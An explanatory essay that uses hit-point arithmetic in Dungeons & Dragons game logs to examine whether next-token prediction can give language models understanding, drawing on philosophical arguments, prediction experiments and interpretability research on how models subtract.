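# Can next-token prediction yield understanding? The example of hit points in a game

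## Hit points, game logs and next-token prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers start training each model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. People still disagree about whether this training can give a model any understanding of what the writing is about. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an introduction to the subject that experts "disagree fiercely" about applying the word "understand" to machine learning models. It adds that the models uncontroversially form statistical representations of their data.

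A monster in a role-playing game is wounded, and a language model processing the written record of the fight predicts a lower number for the monster's hit points. This example makes the dispute easier to examine because the game's rules are short and public, and anyone can check the number.

### Hit points and the ogre

Hit points (HP) measure how much more damage a creature in a game can take before it dies or falls. Dave Arneson, who created *Dungeons & Dragons* (D&D) with Gary Gygax, coined the term. In *Chainmail*, the earlier wargame they built on, one roll of the dice settled whether a character killed the enemy or died, and players did not like losing characters they had grown used to. Arneson let characters survive several blows by giving them a score that dropped with each one, a rule he borrowed from naval wargames.

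A rule that fixes how an event changes the game is a mechanic, and the facts about the game at one moment that the rules depend on, such as each creature's HP, make up the game state. The hit-point mechanic takes one line. In the D&D rules that Roll20, an online platform for tabletop games, publishes, a player subtracts any damage from the creature's current hit points, which cannot go lower than 0. With *h* for the old HP and *d* for the damage:

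new HP = max(0, *h* − *d*)

Losing hit points does nothing to a creature's abilities until the count reaches 0. A game log, the written record of attacks, damage and the resulting HP, might then run as follows (the log is invented):

> The ogre has 42 HP. The arrow hits for 9 damage. The ogre now has __ HP.

The mechanic puts 33 in the blank.

*FIREBALL* (Zhu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of real logs of this sort from nearly 25,000 sessions of D&D on the messaging service Discord, where players used a program called Avrae to roll dice and track the fight. In one simplified exchange, a player shoots an arrow at a dire wolf, Avrae displays the damage and the wolf's new health, and the Dungeon Master, who runs the game, describes the wolf's howl. *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (2025) used 4,071 *FIREBALL* records to compare two language models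 at writing game commands.

Game logs do not always follow the rules. Zhu and colleagues print a status list in which a dead creature has −19 out of 39 HP, although the rules set a minimum of 0. They add that people at a physical table subtract in their heads, write the new value over the old one, and sometimes make mistakes. A language model in training has to match the text, even where the rules would give a different value.

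### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Before a model can process the ogre log, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, punctuation or white space, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that the Qwen models and early Llama models split every number into digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for each number of one to three digits. The arithmetic below follows the second method, in which 42, 9 and 33 are each a single token.

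For each position in the text the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *u*(*w*) is the score of token *w*, then

*p*(*w*) = exp(*u*(*w*)) / Σ exp(*u*(*v*)), with the sum running over all tokens *v*.

The results are all above zero and add up to 1. This probability distribution over the next token is the model's prediction. To print an answer, software then picks one token from the distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe two basic ways to do this. The software can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the ogre example, a model that gives 33 a probability of only 0.2, and every other token less, will print the right answer every time under the first method, so the printed answer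 alone doesn't show how low that probability was.

Training uses the probability itself. The penalty, or loss, for one prediction is

loss = −log₂ *p*(the token that actually came next)

and its unit is the bit. A teaching exercise from Calvin University gives some reference points. A token with probability 0.5, the chance of a coin flip, costs 1 bit; one with the chance of a given face of a die costs about 2.6. At a probability of 0.95 the cost is about 0.07 bits, and at 0.01 about 6.6. Much of the literature takes natural logarithms instead, which changes the unit and nothing else: the loss of 0.693 that Raschka works out for a probability of 0.5 is the same quantity as 1 bit.

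The bits needed to encode a text add up token by token, so splitting a number into digits does not change its total. Suppose a prediction treats all 42 values from 0 to 41 as equally likely. Eleven of them begin with a 3 (the number 3 itself and 30 to 39), so the first digit of 33 takes log₂(42/11), or 1.93 bits, to encode. Picking out 33 from those eleven takes another 3.46 bits. The total is 5.39 bits, the same as if 33 were a single token.

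### Weights, layers and activations

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training starts with weights that predict badly and improves them in a cycle that CSET describes as guessing, checking and updating. The network produces a probability distribution for the next token, and the training program looks up which token came next and computes the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

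Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next token in the text. If every word, number and full stop in the ogre log is one token, the completed log has 20 tokens, and the model makes 19 predictions, each from the tokens before it. Only one of the 19 fills the blank, and the program averages the loss over all of them. Even after a wrong prediction, the model makes its next prediction from the correct text, not from its own guess.

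A stack of layers turns the incoming tokens into the final scores. In the usual design, the transformer, each token first becomes a long list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the one below. Part of every layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The lists that the layers compute for a particular text are the model's activations. The weights are fixed after training, so replacing 42 with 50 in the log changes only the activations.

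The model predicts the blank from the activations at the preceding word, "has". The numbers 42 and 9 can affect that prediction only if attention has carried information about them forward from their positions. To find out whether a model tracks the ogre's HP, researchers therefore look for that value in the activations.

### Pretraining and post-training

Everything described so far is pretraining, the first stage, which uses a large body of existing text. A model with only this training, often called a base model, continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two steps. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example requests with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning or a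 related method makes the preferred kind more likely. This second step rewards the quality of an answer rather than its match with existing text.

The systems people use in 2026 have been through both stages. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Opus 4.7 on large and diverse datasets, and that the model then "underwent substantial post-training". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in the training data, which also includes prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning.

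This makes it harder to infer from a chatbot's answers what next-token prediction can do. If Claude or ChatGPT fills in 33, it may have learned the skill in pretraining, learned it in post-training, or learned it in pretraining and become more reliable through post-training. Base models, and small models that researchers train only to predict the next token, provide better evidence about prediction alone.

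### What the blank costs

We can use the loss to measure how much a prediction has to take into account to do well on the ogre's new HP. The table compares four idealised predictions, each of which spreads its probability evenly over the values it does not rule out.

| What the prediction takes into account | Values left open | Probability of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 999 comes next | 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.97 bits |
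| The new HP is below 42 | 42 (0 to 41) | 0.024 | 5.39 bits |
| The damage is the roll of an eight-sided die plus 3 | 8 (31 to 38) | 0.125 | 3 bits |
| The damage was 9, and 42 − 9 = 33 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The last loss, 0 bits, is a limit that a real model can approach but not reach, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly 1.

A model can predict that HP will fall without predicting the right number. Restricting the prediction to numbers below 42 removes 4.57 of the 9.97 bits, less than half. This requires only knowing that HP goes down after a hit, which a model could learn without relating the size of the drop to the damage. The eight-value prediction does better but still doesn't use the 9 in the log, so it would be the same if the arrow had done 4 damage or 11. Every value it allows is within 5 points of the correct one, so someone who checked only whether the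 answer looked plausible would accept it.

Only the last row uses the damage. It also shows that this blank, unlike most places in a log, can be filled with certainty from the earlier text and the game's mechanic. Where the 9 appears, the average loss cannot fall below 3 bits however much the model trains, because a fair die picked among eight values. Even a loss close to 0 on this one log does not show that the model subtracted, since it might have seen the same line in training. Distinguishing subtraction from recall requires altered logs.

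The loss also doesn't depend on how far off a wrong number is. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, point out that a model incurs the same loss for mistaking a 3 for a 4 as for mistaking it for a 7. In the ogre's case, suppose two models both give the correct number, 33, a probability of 0.1. If one puts the remaining 0.9 on 34 and the other puts it on 7, both incur a loss of 3.32 bits. Zuo and colleagues add a term to the loss that treats nearby numbers as similar. With the setting used in their main experiments, 34 has a similarity to 33 of about 0.88, and 37 has one of about 0.14. Open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters gave more exact answers in arithmetic and in reading clocks and charts when trained with this term than with the ordinary loss.

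So the ordinary loss does leave something out, though probably less than the comparison of single tokens suggests. Over many logs, a model gets the lowest average loss by assigning each value a probability that matches how often it occurs. When the damage is uncertain, those probabilities are concentrated on nearby numbers, such as the eight values from 31 to 38. A model can therefore learn something indirectly about which numbers are close together.

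Dutulescu and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that models often do not "know" what a number represents, and ask how many times the token 153 would have to appear in training before a model could tell how it differs from 154. They cite models that ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Such errors show that a model can use number tokens fluently and still have a poor understanding of quantity. They are weaker evidence about the ogre, because by the same account the problem grows as numbers get longer and rarer, and 42 and 9 are short and common.

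### The two claims in dispute

When someone says that a model which predicts 33 "understands hit points", the remark contains two separate claims.

One view is that the model has learned the mechanic, meaning that some part of the network subtracts the damage from the old HP, whatever the two values are. Supporters often argue that a low enough loss would be hard to reach in any other way. Opponents reply that statistical regularities in the text could let a model predict well without the rule. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) describe the same split in research on board games. One line of work holds that language models learn surface-level statistics, and another that they acquire a world model, an internal representation of a situation and its rules that they use to make predictions. Researchers can test these views directly by changing the log or looking inside the network.

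The other claim is that knowing the mechanic amounts to understanding. Experiments alone do not settle this, because people mean different things by "understanding". It might require only correct answers across many cases, or some grasp of why an arrow reduces an ogre's hit points, or a connection between "HP" and something outside the text.

A person can accept the claim about knowledge and reject the claim about understanding. Avrae, for example, reliably subtracts damage from hit points, but few of the players on Discord would say that it understands what it means for a wolf to be wounded. The comparison is limited because programmers wrote the subtraction into Avrae, while a language model would have had to learn it from the logs.

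## What a training task of prediction implies about the model

People often try to settle both claims without running any experiment, by reasoning from the training task alone. They reason in opposite directions. A sceptic argues:

1. Developers trained the model only to predict the next token.
2. A system trained only to predict does nothing but predict.
3. Predicting tokens is not understanding.
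4. So a model that fills in 33 does not understand hit points.

An optimist starts from the same training task and argues:

1. To predict game logs well, a model has to get the HP numbers right.
2. Those numbers come from a process, the subtraction of damage, and only a model that has captured the process will get them right.
3. Training makes the model predict well.
4. So training gives the model knowledge of the process.

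Both arguments move too fast from the task to what happens inside the network.

### "It only predicts"

The sceptic's premise that the model was trained only to predict the next token is true of base models but not of chatbots, which have also been through post-training. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) objects that next-token training rewards a model for producing the right strings and not for understanding the ideas behind them. The paper proposes training on clusters of interchangeable expressions instead, and reports that this makes models more robust when the subject matter changes. The objection has some force where a log could continue equally well with "the ogre staggers" or "the ogre reels", since ordinary training penalises whichever wording the writer happened not to use. It has much less force where the model must fill in the hit points, because the number 33 has hardly any synonyms and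 rewarding the right string therefore also rewards the right number.

The step from "trained only to predict" to "does nothing but predict" is weaker. Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people who take this step confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, yet someone working on a maths problem is not thinking about either. Alexander adds that a second process does much of the shaping within a lifetime. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. In an example Alexander admits is oversimplified, a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but a child who has learned addition simply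 adds. For a language model, the company that develops it takes the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predictive coding. What the model does with a given text depends on the structures this training has built.

Alexander's best example is a study by a team at Anthropic of how Claude internally predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token task. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare that with the expected length. The team found that Claude represents such counts along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by an operation that amounts to rotating the curves. Tracking a count that rises towards a limit is fairly similar to tracking an HP total that falls towards 0.

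The comparison with brains is less secure. Predictive coding is one theory among others, and Alexander calls it a close but inexact analogue of next-token training. But his argument doesn't depend on the comparison. It requires only that the training target and the resulting mechanism be different things, and the line-break case is a decent example of that. We can't tell from the argument which mechanism a particular model has. Next-token training on game logs could produce a model that subtracts the damage from the hit points, or one that just writes a somewhat smaller number after a hit.

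In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that anyone who says a language model only predicts tokens could just as well say that it only does linear algebra. Nobody says this, they argue, because training adjusts the model's calculations to predict words. But developers then adjust the model to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning its function changes again. Play-Doh's function changed in a similar way. It started as a wallpaper cleaner, but once children played with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and reworked it for that use, with colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant. But the company doesn't seem to have changed the basic product to lubricate better, so the three philosophers still count it as a water displacer.

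On this view a chatbot is like Play-Doh, in that it was made for one purpose and then adapted for another. The argument doesn't apply to a base model, however. A small network trained on game logs and never adapted for another purpose would still count as a next-token predictor by this test.

Grzankowski and colleagues' argument about explanation does cover base models. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so that fact can't explain why the baseball model knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. An explanation has to mention what each model has learned about how its tokens relate. They compare the phrase "just a next-token predictor" with the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. Organisms copy genes, but to explain which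 genes spread, biologists also need to consider the organisms that carry them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a similar point about its own experiments, in which three differently trained models behaved differently even though all of them predict tokens. Token prediction therefore doesn't explain the difference.

"It predicts the next token" is true of a language model but explains little. To explain why one model completes the ogre log with 33 and another with 37, we need to know what else is going on in each. But "what it has learned about how its tokens relate" is a loose description that fits both a model that subtracts and one that merely associates hits with smaller numbers. Grzankowski and colleagues don't claim that language models understand what they write. They set that question aside and note only that a mechanism for predicting words could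 in principle also use their meanings. That is enough to put in doubt the sceptic's third premise, which presupposes that predicting and understanding exclude each other.

### The case for keeping the objective in view

Grzankowski and colleagues oppose a view for which they quote Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. He calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does, and he thinks people should keep reminding themselves of it. When a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model is, strictly speaking, predicting which words are likely to come next given the statistics of human writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good prediction. In the same way, a model given the ogre log is predicting which number is likely to follow those sentences, not judging how badly the ogre is hurt. Shanahan's practical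 concern is that these systems can write like people while working very differently, so users who apply their ordinary intuitions may expect too much of a model in one place and too little in another.

Shanahan doesn't think post-training changes much. The model still produces a distribution over tokens, but now gives more probability to words that human raters approve of. His view is mostly compatible with the Play-Doh argument, despite seeming to contradict it, because a chatbot can have a new function and still compute the same kind of output. Shanahan describes what the network computes, while Grzankowski and colleagues describe what developers have selected it to do.

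Shanahan is even more cautious about the word "believes". Someone who believes that Burundi lies south of Rwanda can look at a map and change their mind if they are wrong. A bare language model has nothing outside the text to check its words against. It may encode the fact, but so does an encyclopedia, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia has beliefs. Knowing that the word "Burundi" is likely to come next is also different from knowing where Burundi is. Shanahan does not rule out that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. He thinks the word becomes less misleading as developers connect models to outside sources of information, cameras or robots.

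Shanahan's caution applies more clearly to "the model believes that the ogre is wounded" than to "the model subtracts 9 from 42." He grants that logic doesn't depend on subject matter, so a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection to saying that it reasons. The same should hold for subtraction, since 42 minus 9 is 33 whether or not there is an ogre. He also allows that training might produce mechanisms of this kind if they are the best way to predict, but he worries that we can't trust the model's answers to come from valid steps without looking inside it. His position is therefore compatible with the claim that a model has learned the mechanic, but it counts more heavily against moving from that claim to talk of belief and understanding.

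### "Good prediction needs the process"

The optimist's argument is about as old as large language models. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) recounts that Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, in their 2019 paper on GPT-2, hypothesised that a model with enough capacity would begin to learn the tasks that appear in text in order to predict the text better. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, later made the stronger claim, as reported by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow".

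Yudkowsky uses the idea to argue that predicting human text can demand more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the list could easily have picked the primes first and multiplied them. A predictor that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factorise it, which is very hard for large numbers. Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. Suppose a Dungeon Master subtracts 9 from 42 and writes 31 by mistake. To predict the 31, a model would need information showing that this person was likely to slip in that direction at that moment.

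These examples concern the lowest loss that anyone could reach in principle. They are much weaker evidence of what a particular network will learn, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that GPT obviously won't predict the factors of products of large primes. Similarly, the program that rolls dice in a game often uses a formula whose output only appears random. With enough earlier rolls, an ideal predictor might work out the formula's state and predict that the arrow will do 9 damage, avoiding even the 3 bits of loss that a fair die would make unavoidable. This doesn't imply that a language model trained on game logs will learn to do the same.

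Readers argued over this distinction in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One objected that the loss a given system can achieve depends on its own limits and architecture, so the minimum of the loss function is a poor guide to it. Another replied that Yudkowsky only needed the weaker point that training on text still rewards improvement after a model reaches human ability. I think the reply is right about his argument, but the weaker point doesn't establish the optimist's conclusion. While a model gives 33 less than its full probability, some loss remains, and learning to subtract would remove it. This is a reason to expect training to push the model towards subtraction, but whether the push is strong enough depends on the size of the network, how often such logs occur and what easier improvements are available.

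The optimist can cite a proof as well as an analogy. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that optimising next-token prediction over recurrent networks yields a model whose output is hard to tell from real text. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one token at a time. When the model is given the beginning of a document from the same source as its training data and writes the next *k* tokens, no algorithm below a certain length that examines only *k* tokens can distinguish its continuation from the real one. The required network size grows only polynomially with *k* and does not depend on the length of the documents.

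A very short algorithm can check a subtraction. If *k* is at least 20, the window can contain the whole ogre log, and a checker could read off the old HP, the damage and the new HP. If the real logs follow the mechanic and the model's logs often break it, the checker will tell them apart, which the theorem rules out for a sufficiently optimised model. So a model that predicts well enough must usually get the subtraction right on logs like those in the training data. A model that failed only on very rare combinations of numbers would be hard to catch this way. The guarantee also covers only what the model writes, not how it arrives at it.

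*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) argues that the next-token objective has a defect that no amount of data or scale removes, and that the remedy is an extra term that connects predictions across contexts. Ordinary loss does score each prediction separately, against the text that actually follows. A model could predict "33 HP" in one log and "lost 8 HP" in another that describes the same hit in other words, and the loss would not directly compare the two. If they were inconsistent, training on good data would usually penalise at least one of them, so the defect may not matter much for simple game logs.

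### A table of every fight

A system can give right answers without using the process that first produced them. The standard example is a machine that Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which holds a conversation by looking everything up. A team of programmers writes down every typed conversation that could fit in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible. After each sentence someone types, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything typed, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers.

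Block aimed this argument at the view that intelligence is just a capacity to respond sensibly. If he is right, how a system produces its responses also matters. Ben-Yami disputes this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. For hit points, the disagreement raises the practical question of whether tests of a model's answers alone can distinguish a table from a rule.

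A complete table never gives a wrong answer, but it soon becomes impossible to build. Block considers this objection. With 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and a hundred sentences in an hour, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is reasonable for a claim about the concept of intelligence, but a language model has to fit on actual computers.

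Suppose a dragon has 2,000 HP and takes twenty hits, each for 1 to 100 damage. The log lists the damage from each hit but gives the dragon's HP only at the end. There are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible sequences of damage. Even a model trained on 10 trillion different fights would see only about one sequence in 10²⁷. If it gives the right final HP for sequences picked at random, it can't be looking them up, and must have learned something far shorter than a table of every sequence and its result.

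Hector Levesque used a similar count to argue against the Chinese Room, John Searle's story of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book without knowing the language. Levesque replaces the conversation with a much simpler task, adding numbers, and argues that even this is too complex to do without the appropriate mental qualities. A book that listed the answer for every set of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. A book that fits in a room has to contain a method for adding instead, and a person who follows that method is adding.

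The number of cases a model would have to memorise depends heavily on how the log is written. If the log prints the dragon's HP after every hit, as many logs do, the next value depends only on the current HP and the latest damage. That makes 200,000 cases (2,000 × 100), which a large model could plausibly memorise. The ogre example, with its single arrow, has even fewer. So the argument that a table of every case would be impossibly large doesn't apply to the example as it stands, and is strong only when a model has to combine many hits itself.

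Even then, a model can compress the logs without learning the right rule. If every damage value from 1 to 100 is equally likely, a model that treats all 1,981 possible results for the dragon as equally likely needs about 11 bits to encode the result. Twenty hits remove 1,010 HP on average, so a model that only counts the hits can predict that the answer is probably near 990, which reduces the encoding to about 9.1 bits. Adding up the tens and estimating the sum of the last digits reduces it to about 5.7 bits, and adding the full values reduces it to 0.

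These methods are all far smaller than the table and all improve prediction, but only full addition follows the mechanic. Training may not produce full addition, particularly if long fights without running totals are rare. If one log in a thousand contains such a fight, the remaining 5.7 bits add less than 0.006 bits to the average loss per log. Regularities that give right or nearly right predictions in common cases without following the mechanic are called shortcuts, and ruling them out requires tests designed to detect them.

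### People against small models

If predicting text well required understanding it, one might expect people to beat weak language models. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using models that were small or early even by the standards of the time. They recruited 60 people from their lab's staff and advisers and from a Facebook group, and paid them $30 an hour. On a website, each person worked through a random passage of web text, guessing the single most likely next token and seeing the correct one before moving on to the next.

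The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has only about 125 million parameters, beat every person in the study. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar way tokenizers split text. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens.

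Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens rather than to make a single best guess, so a second experiment estimated people's probabilities. Because nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, 54 participants saw passages with two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They chose one of eleven percentages to say how likely each token was. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated people's perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits, as for the eight possible values of the ogre's HP, is a perplexity of 8. People again did worse than GPT-2 small.

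This second result is less reliable. Some players found the scoring confusing, and the estimate is worse for people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence, even if they are good at language. The estimate also assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. The accuracy experiment avoids those problems and supports the same conclusion, so the broad finding looks sound.

The same people could write far more coherent text than GPT-2 could. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing and prediction are very different tasks. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including choices of wording and punctuation that don't affect whether the text makes sense. An enormous memory for names and facts also helps in predicting web text.

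Anyone who treats average prediction as a measure of understanding would have to accept that GPT-Neo-125M understands web pages better than the people who read them. The result doesn't support the sceptic either, because a model can predict better than people on average and still be good or bad at any particular thing. In the ogre log, 18 of the 19 predictions are not about the new HP. A D&D player might well be worse than a small model at predicting whether the next sentence starts with "The" or "It", and still always get the 33 right. To find out whether a model has learned the mechanic, researchers have to score the HP prediction separately and repeat the test with different numbers.

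## Knowing a rule and following a shortcut

A model can subtract if it fills in 33 and still fills in the right number when someone changes the 42 and the 9. It may still have learned little about hit points. In many fights, the creature loses a different amount of HP from the damage number in the log, and in some it loses none.

We can say that a model knows a mechanic if it gets new and unusual cases right because of the rule. New cases exclude recall because their numbers are unlikely to have occurred together in training, and unusual cases exclude shortcuts. The rule must be the reason for the answer because a model can also be right for some other reason, such as copying a number that happens to be correct. If the rule is the reason, changing the rule should change the answer.

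### Seven versions of the ogre log

In D&D, some creatures take only half damage from certain attacks, rounded down. Temporary hit points absorb damage before the ordinary ones do, and healing cannot raise a creature above its maximum. If *t* is the creature's temporary HP, an attack gives

new HP = max(0, *h* − max(0, *d* − *t*))

where *d* now stands for the damage that reaches this particular creature. That is half the number in the log if the creature takes half damage, and 0 if the attack misses or hits someone else. Healing by *r* points with a maximum of *M* gives

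new HP = min(*M*, *h* + *r*)

The table applies these rules to seven invented logs, each with the ogre at 42 HP, and compares the results with two shortcuts.

| What happens | Correct HP | "Write a smaller number" | "Subtract the last number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arrow hits the ogre for 9 | 33 | Can be right | 33, right |
| The ogre takes half damage from arrows, and one hits it for 9 | 38 | Can be right | 33, wrong |
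| The ogre has 5 temporary HP, and an arrow hits it for 9 | 38 | Can be right | 33, wrong |
| The ogre's maximum is 45 HP, and a potion heals it for 9 | 45 | Wrong | 33, wrong |
| An arrow that would have done 9 damage misses | 42 | Wrong | 33, wrong |
| A giant hits the ogre for 60 | 0 | Can be right | −18, wrong |
| An arrow hits a goblin beside the ogre for 9 | 42 | Wrong | 33, wrong |

The shortcut "write a smaller number" fails whenever the ogre's HP stays the same or rises. When HP falls, it doesn't determine which smaller number is right, so most of the bits in the earlier comparison remain. "Subtract the last number" always gives a definite answer, but that answer is correct only for the plain hit. Still, if 95 of every 100 logs record plain hits, this shortcut is right at least 95% of the time.

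Training could also patch the shortcut. "Never go below 0" corrects the answer for the giant's blow, and "copy the old HP if the word 'misses' appears" corrects it for the missed arrow. Each patch lowers the loss a little, and a model with enough of them would pass all seven tests. Patching is harder when conditions combine. Suppose the ogre takes half damage from arrows and also has 5 temporary HP. The 9 damage becomes 4, the temporary HP absorb all of it, and the ogre stays at 42. A model that learned the two adjustments separately might apply them in the wrong order, subtracting the 5 temporary HP first and then halving the remaining 4 damage to 2, which would leave the ogre at 40.

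Some of the answers are also too easy to copy, because the 45 and both 42s already appear in their logs. If the ogre's maximum is 60 instead of 45, the potion brings the ogre to 51 HP, which the model can't copy. A model that confuses temporary HP with half damage would get the correct answer, 38, both times. With 3 temporary HP instead of 5, the correct answer changes to 36, and a model with this confusion would get it wrong.

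A tester can check whether the answer depends on the rule by changing the rule. A log might begin with a house rule that healing may exceed the maximum. The ogre with a maximum of 45 should then end up at 51, and a model that still writes 45 is following the usual rules of such games instead of the stated ones. Real logs sometimes show negative HP, like the dead creature at −19 in the records of Zhu and colleagues, so a model trained on them could plausibly predict −18 after the blow for 60. Stating the minimum of 0 in the log removes this ambiguity.

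### How a model subtracts

Arithmetic is only part of this test, but it is the part researchers have studied in the most detail. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained models, including two versions of Llama 3, solve short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They did not train the models further on arithmetic, because they wanted to find the mechanism that ordinary language-model training produces.

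The researchers' main method was to replace one part of the model's computation and see how the answer changed. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced a single component's activation with the one it had produced on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability then moved from 158 towards 38, the component mattered. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the text. There the other main part of each layer, the MLP, produces the answer. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the incoming activations and adds its own contribution to the output.

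About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the later half of the network. Most responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the tokens in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a particular remainder after division. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because each neuron follows its own rough rule and none carries out the subtraction.

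A made-up bag of four heuristics shows how this can give an exact answer. For 42 − 9, suppose that one neuron raises the scores of results from 30 to 40, another of odd numbers, a third of multiples of 3, and a fourth of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 33 meets all four conditions. If each neuron adds 2 points to every token that meets its condition, 33 gets 8 points, while 39, which meets three conditions, gets 6. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, so 33 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as 39. Among the numbers from 0 to 41, the probability of 33 is about 64%, rising to about 96% if each neuron adds 4 points instead.

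To check that the model actually uses these heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues switched them off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. The model often still got the answer because other heuristics supported it too. In a second test, they identified the heuristics that should apply to a particular problem and removed neurons from several of them at once. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

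The bag of heuristics also makes mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, which counted against their first suspicion that the model had too few heuristics for those problems. Instead, the neurons added less in total to the correct answer's score, as in the made-up example when each adds 2 points instead of 4. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public copies from many stages of training, the heuristics built up gradually and already produced most of the correct answers at the earliest stage examined. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different method.

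People chose the categories, so a neuron that fits "results between 150 and 180" may do something else that nobody has thought to look for. These models also have a single token for each number up to some limit, while the pencil-and-paper method works on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that split numbers into digits might work differently.

Other researchers describe the arithmetic differently. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to trace the steps inside a model as a graph, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team found that this model adds two-digit numbers using two pathways, one for the rough size of the result and one for its finer detail. If a model did something similar for the ogre, one pathway would place the answer in the low thirties and the other would work out that it ends in 3. *Modular Arithmetic*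 (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position and confirms by intervention that they affect the answer. It also describes Kantamneni and Tegmark's proposal that models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like turning the hands of a clock. These accounts may describe parts of the same process, or different models may do different things, and *Modular Arithmetic* treats the question as open.

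In a game log, the subtraction is part of a story, and it is not obvious that the same neurons would take part. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this on three base Llama 3 models, using the same problems written as symbols, as Python code and as short word problems. A compact set of neurons was important in all three forms. Removing these neurons quickly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. Keeping them and neutralising the other MLP neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of that ability for addition and subtraction.

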